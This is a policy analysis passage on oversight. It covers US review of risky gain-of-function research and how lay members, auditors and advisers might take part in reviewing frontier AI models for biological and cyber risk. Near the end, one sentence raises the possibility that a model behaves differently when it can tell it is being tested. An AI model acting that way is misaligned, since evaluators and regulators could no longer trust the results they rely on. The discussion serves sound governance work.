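3. If the funding agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must ensure that the project does not become banned research.
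4. A single federal review body examines these papers and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the university's committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan.

The applicant therefore helps write the main evidence that reviewers use to judge the application. This is ordinary practice in research funding, but it brings back the problem Osterholm complained about. The policy provides some protection. The federal body can ask for more information, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies can tell it what they know. The federal body can also audit up to 25% of the projects whose researchers attested each year that the rules did not apply.

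The policy calls the new body an "independent third-party review body", although the federal funding agencies set it up and government officials will be among its members. The other members will be specialists in subjects such as microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement, with no seats for members of the public.

The new body should be more open than the old panel. ASPR's summary of the policy describes the body as "public-facing". The policy requires it to "provide the names" of its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but does not specify who will receive the names. The body must also publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out information that could compromise security, commercial secrets or individuals' privacy. Depending on how much is left out, the report could range from a useful account of each project to a single page of totals.

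| | Biosecurity board | Health department panel | 2026 review body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Advice on policy, and on the 2012 papers | Review of proposals before funding | Review of proposals before funding |
| Members | Outside experts, with nonvoting officials | Not published | Officials and experts |
| Names | Published | Not published | Required, but publication not specified |
| Public seat | Optional field of expertise | None known | None |
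| Final decision | Government or journals | Funding agency | Funding agency |

### Who reviews the work now

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to set up the new body and 120 days, until November 17, to issue their instructions. The government does not appear to have announced the body's members or its first meeting. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes updated to mid-November, still showed NIH's instructions as pending.

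Projects that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remain paused until both are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). For now, the pause largely takes the place of federal review. Local biosafety committees continue to review other experiments, and their community members still vote.

The new university committees will not necessarily include such members. The policy requires each committee to have at least five people with enough scientific expertise to review this research, but it only encourages universities to add people from the local community. Any who join may have to sign nondisclosure agreements.

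The biosecurity board still exists in law because Congress wrote it into a statute in December 2022, but it has shrunk. Its minutes from February 2022 list 16 voting members. NIH's current list has five, so three people would now make a quorum. The most recent meeting listed was in November 2024. The charter NIH displays was due to expire in April 2026 unless the health department renewed it. The department can't repeal the statute, but it can leave seats empty and call no meetings, much as the Department of Energy did at Hanford.

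The board's last listed assignment was to recommend ways to reduce the risks from computer models, including AI models, that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. That assignment was tied to the 2024 policy, which no longer applies. The 2026 policy instead requires the White House science office to convene an interagency group to follow developments involving both biology and AI.

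## What these arrangements suggest for frontier AI risk review

Government agencies, developers and hired experts already review the risks of frontier AI, mostly in private. Neither the federal order behind the American review nor the disclosure and audit rules in California and Illinois reserve a place for lay members. Any forecast of how lay members would perform must therefore be inferred from the nuclear and biological programs, which differ from AI in several important ways.

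### What developers and governments withhold

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and the detailed results can be dangerous themselves. A report that a model helped a novice grow a virus might list the steps where the help mattered, and such a list is close to a set of instructions. Results from hacking tests can reveal flaws in software that people still use.

Developers also withhold information about their security weaknesses, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards or steal its weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds). They keep the capabilities of unreleased models secret, along with commercial information such as training methods.

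These secrets stay sensitive for very different lengths of time. A developer can describe a software flaw once users have installed the fix, and a new model's abilities are much less secret once it is released. Instructions for making a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades, as did the 1940s enrichment design that Iraq used. Delayed disclosure may come too late for a sick weapons worker, but it could work well for much of this information if each kind has its own delay.

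Most secrets about frontier AI belong to companies, but the government's own tests can be classified. A lay member might need a security clearance to read part of a file and have to sign a company's nondisclosure agreement to read the rest.

### Who sees the evidence now

#### The federal review

The American review before release is based on the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2, 2026. The review covers only cyber capabilities, which agencies measure through a classified process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the Defense Department, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", a chosen group that gets early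 access. The order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms and expressly does not authorize a licensing requirement.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Only the participating companies would see it, and the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names six of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. That month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

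Early access to models is fairly broad. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, wrote that roughly 100 organizations have it, chosen by unpublished criteria. But the public may be learning less than before. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, to stop publishing its assessments.

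It is also unclear how voluntary the program is. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration reportedly approved a broad launch on July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also written by Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Whether the program is voluntary matters for lay access because a company that is free to leave can do so if it dislikes who reads its files.

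#### The state laws

State laws make more information public. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in certain ways, to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Giving expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of those ways. With each new model, the developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

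Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the removed text for five years. They also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Only staff with a specific need to know can read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

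New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read this material on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The developer then publishes the audit report with redactions, and even the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the redacted version.

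While Illinois's AI bill was in committee, John Curran, the state Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in it to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then clarified who could do the job, and the final law requires "demonstrated competence", which makes sense because auditors have to understand the tests. A layperson like Curran's neighbor can still read the redacted report and tell the state about an incident, but has no part in the review.

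#### Europe

The European Union's AI Act sets up an advisory forum with members from industry, universities and civil society, but gives them no right to see developers' test results. A separate panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission to a serious risk and ask it to demand information from a developer. The forum therefore has less access to information than the panel, although its members have a wider range of viewpoints.

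Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers and publishes some of its findings. It relies on technical staff.

### How AI differs from a nuclear site

Hazel O'Leary could order the Department of Energy to review its own files, but no official has similar power over a developer's training methods. Officials can release the government's rules and test results, but they need the developer's consent or a law to release most other information.

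AI reviews are also much faster. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, and reports of the government's approval came 12 days later. The Oak Ridge health panel spent more than five years getting the names of secret materials disclosed. The effort was worthwhile because people were still living with the effects of the old releases, but after a delay that long, a developer might already have replaced the AI model under review.

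Evidence about a model can go out of date while the model is still in use. De Mooy points out that a small amount of further training can change what a model can do without taking it over the computing threshold at which a law applies. The plutonium in the soil at Rocky Flats, by contrast, will still be there for the next board to measure. An opinion on an AI model should therefore name the version the panel examined and lapse after a major change.

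The hardest difference to deal with may be that most frontier AI hazards are not tied to a local community, so, as with pandemic flu, it is hard to decide whom a lay member would represent. One of the best arguments for lay members on site boards, that they know local details such as who drinks from which well, mostly doesn't apply.

Cyberattacks are a partial exception. The executive order singles out rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as needing help with their defenses. Someone who runs a rural hospital's computers may know that installing an urgent update takes six weeks because it stops the scanners from working. A specialist who assumes that everyone updates within days could underestimate the harm from releasing a model.

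Workers could also serve as lay members. On the radiation compensation board, Brad Clawson recognized code words from his years at nuclear plants. A former safety tester at an AI company might know which records should exist, though anyone who still owned the company's shares would have to stay out of reviews of that company.

### Testing each route to the evidence

The ratings below are inferences from how each arrangement worked elsewhere.

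| Route | Secrets held by companies | Review in weeks | No local community | Fast-changing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | Summaries and redacted text only | Summary may appear on release day | Anyone can take part | Better for yearly frameworks than for one model |
| Pressing for release | Government can release its own rules and findings | Too slow | Anyone can take part | Records may come after the model is out of date |
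| Cleared lay members | Need company agreements too | Only if cleared in advance | Someone must decide whom they represent | Good if members serve for years |
| Independent technical adviser | Needs guaranteed access | Works if the contract is already in place | Adviser needs a public body to answer to | Best suited |
| Legal right to ask | Exception for business secrets could be very wide | Too slow for one release | Anyone could ask | Useful between releases |
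| Seats on a company committee | Company can grant access itself | Fastest | Company would probably choose the members | Good if members also review later changes |

A panel that used only *the public record* could begin immediately. Its members would read developers' frameworks and ask about the redactions, which California requires developers to justify. But developers may publish the risk summary on the same day as the model, too late for the panel to advise on the release. The panel would do better to focus on the frameworks, which developers must review every year.

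Outsiders have already pressed for the release of the federal framework, with little success. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that a nonprofit filed on September 1 against two federal departments and two White House offices. The government soon produced 132 pages but had redacted nearly everything of interest, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the nonprofit in September.

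When Conner wrote in mid-October, the framework had been secret for more than two months. That is short compared with the fight over Hanford's records, but long enough for two complete 30-day reviews. Lay people would probably do better to press for the rules and the totals than for test results. De Mooy suggests publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the number of models reviewed, and the length and outcome of each review. Export controls have worked in a similar way for decades. The government published the encryption key length that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods classified.

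*Giving lay members security clearances* would let them read the government's classified tests, but not a developer's commercial secrets. Congress would have to give them a right to both. The radiation compensation board has such a right, but most of the secret information it receives comes from the Department of Energy, which can't withdraw from the program as a developer in a voluntary program can. If lay access led developers to hand over less, the government's own experts would lose evidence too. The Center for American Progress argues that companies can't really refuse, which would reduce this risk, but an unwritten threat is a poor basis for a right of access.

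An *independent technical adviser* seems the best fit for evidence that is both secret and highly technical, because the adviser can keep up with the field between reviews. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for the federal review, with the Defense Department bringing in federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and do not rely on developers' money. It objects that the NSA's director currently both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it.

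These centers would be independent of the companies but less so of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and already gives them contracts. They could probably catch technical errors, but they would have reason to be careful about criticizing the NSA. They would also answer to officials, whereas the experts who watched the Los Alamos auditors answered to a citizens' group.

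The Illinois auditor depends on the developer it audits. The developer picks the auditor, pays the bill and can hire someone else next year, although the law bars financial interests between them and the developer can't tie payment to the result. At Los Alamos, both sides agreed on the auditor, and the Justice Department ran the account. Illinois could copy part of this by choosing auditors itself and paying them from fees on developers. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the law.

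A *legal right to ask* would be new for AI companies, because the Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies. French rules give nuclear operators a month to answer an ordinary request, which would use up an entire 30-day review. In American nuclear licensing, the Mothers for Peace spent more than three years on a request that failed. Such a right would be more useful for questions about an accident or a model already in use.

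*Seats on a company's own committee* would be the quickest to set up. The company owns most of the secrets, so it could show them to outside members who sign a nondisclosure agreement, much as a university shows its biosafety committee a researcher's plans. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. Two outside members could sit in on that decision.

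The weakness is that the company would probably choose the members and could remove them. Biosafety committees have a similar problem, but institutions must keep outside members on them or risk losing federal research money. A law could require AI developers to publish the members' names and redacted minutes that record each outside member's objections, so readers could tell whether those members did anything.

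### A 30-day review of a biological risk

Suppose Congress added biology to the federal review. A developer wants to release a model, and its framework requires stronger safeguards if the model at least doubles a novice's chance of completing a difficult laboratory procedure. The developer asks 200 people with no training in biology to try a harmless version of the procedure. Of the 100 who can use the model, 20 succeed, compared with 12 of the 100 who have only the internet.

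(20 ÷ 100) ÷ (12 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.67

The best estimate is that the model raises a novice's chance of success by about two-thirds, which is below the threshold, but this estimate is based on only 32 successes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.2 times the chance without the model, so the model might make no difference or might triple the chance of success. If success rates stayed the same, the developer would need about 1,300 people in each group to bring the top of that range down to two, which is more than it could realistically test in 30 days.

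The government therefore has to decide whether to rely on the best estimate and let the release go ahead, or to require stronger safeguards until the developer has ruled out a doubling. The radiation compensation program faced a similar choice and tends to favor the worker. Calculating the range of uncertainty doesn't settle who should get the benefit of the doubt.

#### Getting members ready

Lay members could help with that decision only if they already had clearances. A Q clearance for the compensation board could take up to a year, so someone who applied on the first day of the AI review might not be cleared until 11 months after it ended. Even if officials met the 180-day target in that board's statute, the clearance would come five months after the review ended.

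The government would need a standing panel. If it had six members with staggered three-year terms, two would leave each year. Officials would have to start clearing their replacements at least a year ahead, ideally with three or four candidates in case some failed the check or withdrew. Members would also need nondisclosure agreements with every participating company. Settling one standard agreement beforehand would be much easier than negotiating with a company's lawyers during the 30 days.

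The workload would be a problem for volunteers. The Cambridge residents spent about 100 hours on their review. Fitting that into 30 days would take more than three hours every day. Members would have to learn how the tests work before a review began, and the government would have to pay them if it wanted people with ordinary jobs to serve.

#### The timetable

With all of that in place, a review might run as follows:

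1. **Days 1 to 3.** Members receive the developer's threshold, its test plan and a list of the relevant documents. They ask for anything that seems to be missing.
2. **Days 4 to 16.** Government specialists repeat some of the tests. A technical adviser who answers to the panel reads the developer's full results.
3. **Days 17 to 22.** Members question the developer, the specialists and someone whose job is to argue against release. Choosing that critic in advance would guard against a one-sided briefing of the kind that Michael Osterholm alleged in the bird flu case.
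4. **Days 23 to 26.** Members write their opinion and any dissents.
5. **Days 27 to 30.** Officials and the developer check the public version for secrets, and the agency makes its decision.

The check for secrets could easily take longer than four days. The panel could save time by agreeing in advance on a short public form. It might record whether the model crossed the threshold, whether members saw everything they asked for, and how they voted, none of which would help anyone make a pathogen. Officials could review the longer explanation for secrets afterward.

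If reviewers had 30 days to assess a model, the rule for what happens after a missed deadline would affect how everyone behaved before it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal system in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could release their models anyway. De Mooy also wants release to be the default after a missed deadline, because officials could otherwise hold a model back indefinitely without giving a reason.

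That is a fair concern, but a developer could then benefit from handing over an important file on day 28. Congress could stop the clock until the file arrives. It could also give a dissenting member a quick appeal to a senior official, like the one on the Department of Energy's classified research board. The appeal wouldn't be of much use unless it suspended the release, because a developer can't reliably recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

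### Questions for lay members and questions for specialists

Lay members could help decide how much risk is acceptable, including whether a doubling is the right threshold in the example. California and Illinois let developers define their own thresholds, and the Illinois auditor checks mainly whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. A developer that set its threshold carelessly could therefore pass its audit. The dispute over soil at Rocky Flats was largely about the acceptable dose, which suggests that this gap matters.

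Lay members could also judge whether the specialists had enough access. A member doesn't need to know any biology to compare the list of documents the specialists requested with the list of those they received. If the developer refused to let the specialists test the model without its safeguards, members could ask why and report the refusal.

Lay members could also examine the reasons for redactions. Suppose a developer wants to remove both the name of a procedure and the number of people who tried it. The name might help an attacker, but the number would only show readers how uncertain the result is. A lay member could see the difference and object to removing the number. In harder cases, the member would need a specialist to explain whether a passage was dangerous.

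Other questions need specialists throughout, because only people with the right training can tell whether a harmless procedure is a good substitute for making a weapon, whether the testers knew how to get the best out of the model, or whether the model behaved differently because it could tell it was being tested. A lay member who felt confident about these questions after a week of briefings would probably harm the review.

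### The case against lay seats

Expert audit may be enough. The tests are difficult, and the specialists who audited Los Alamos got the laboratory to make changes it might never have made for a residents' board. Elected representatives could then decide how much risk to accept. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that representative government, not private companies acting alone, should decide how society manages these risks. If Congress set a threshold and required developers to rule out a doubling, specialists could apply the rule, and a lay panel would have much less to do.

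This argument is strong and seems right for any question that a legislature has answered. But so far the states have let developers set the thresholds, and the federal standard is classified. Legislators would also have trouble updating a rule as fast as the models change. A lay panel would be most useful for the decisions legislators leave open, and its opinions might help them see which of those decisions to make themselves.

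Lay seats could also make a review look better than it is. De Mooy expects that companies could advertise that a model had completed the 30-day review, and public participation would make that claim more persuasive. If the members had seen only a slide presentation, the claim would falsely reassure buyers and voters. The panel should therefore be able to say publicly that it did not see enough to give an opinion. If it does, the company should have to repeat that statement whenever it mentions the review.

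The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could use secret control over releases to reward friends and punish enemies. A panel would do little to prevent this if that administration chose its members and could remove them. The Department of Energy's overhaul of the Hanford board shows how easily a sponsor can replace critics. Fixed terms and appointments by several authorities would help, but the panel would take longer to create.

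Wider access raises the risk of leaks. The public records of the earlier programs contain little sign of lay members giving away secrets, but this offers only weak reassurance about AI, because few of those members had access to anything that a foreign government or a competitor would pay much for. The roughly 100 organizations that already have early access to models are a poor comparison for six more readers, because using a model is different from reading a file on how to defeat its safeguards.

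The panel could reduce the danger of a leak by not reading laboratory procedures, which its members rarely need. They do need the success rates, the threshold, the list of missing tests and the arguments on each side. Their adviser could read the most hazardous passages on the developer's premises, under restrictions like those Illinois allows for auditors. Members would then depend on the adviser for those passages, which is a real loss, but a leaked procedure could not be taken back.
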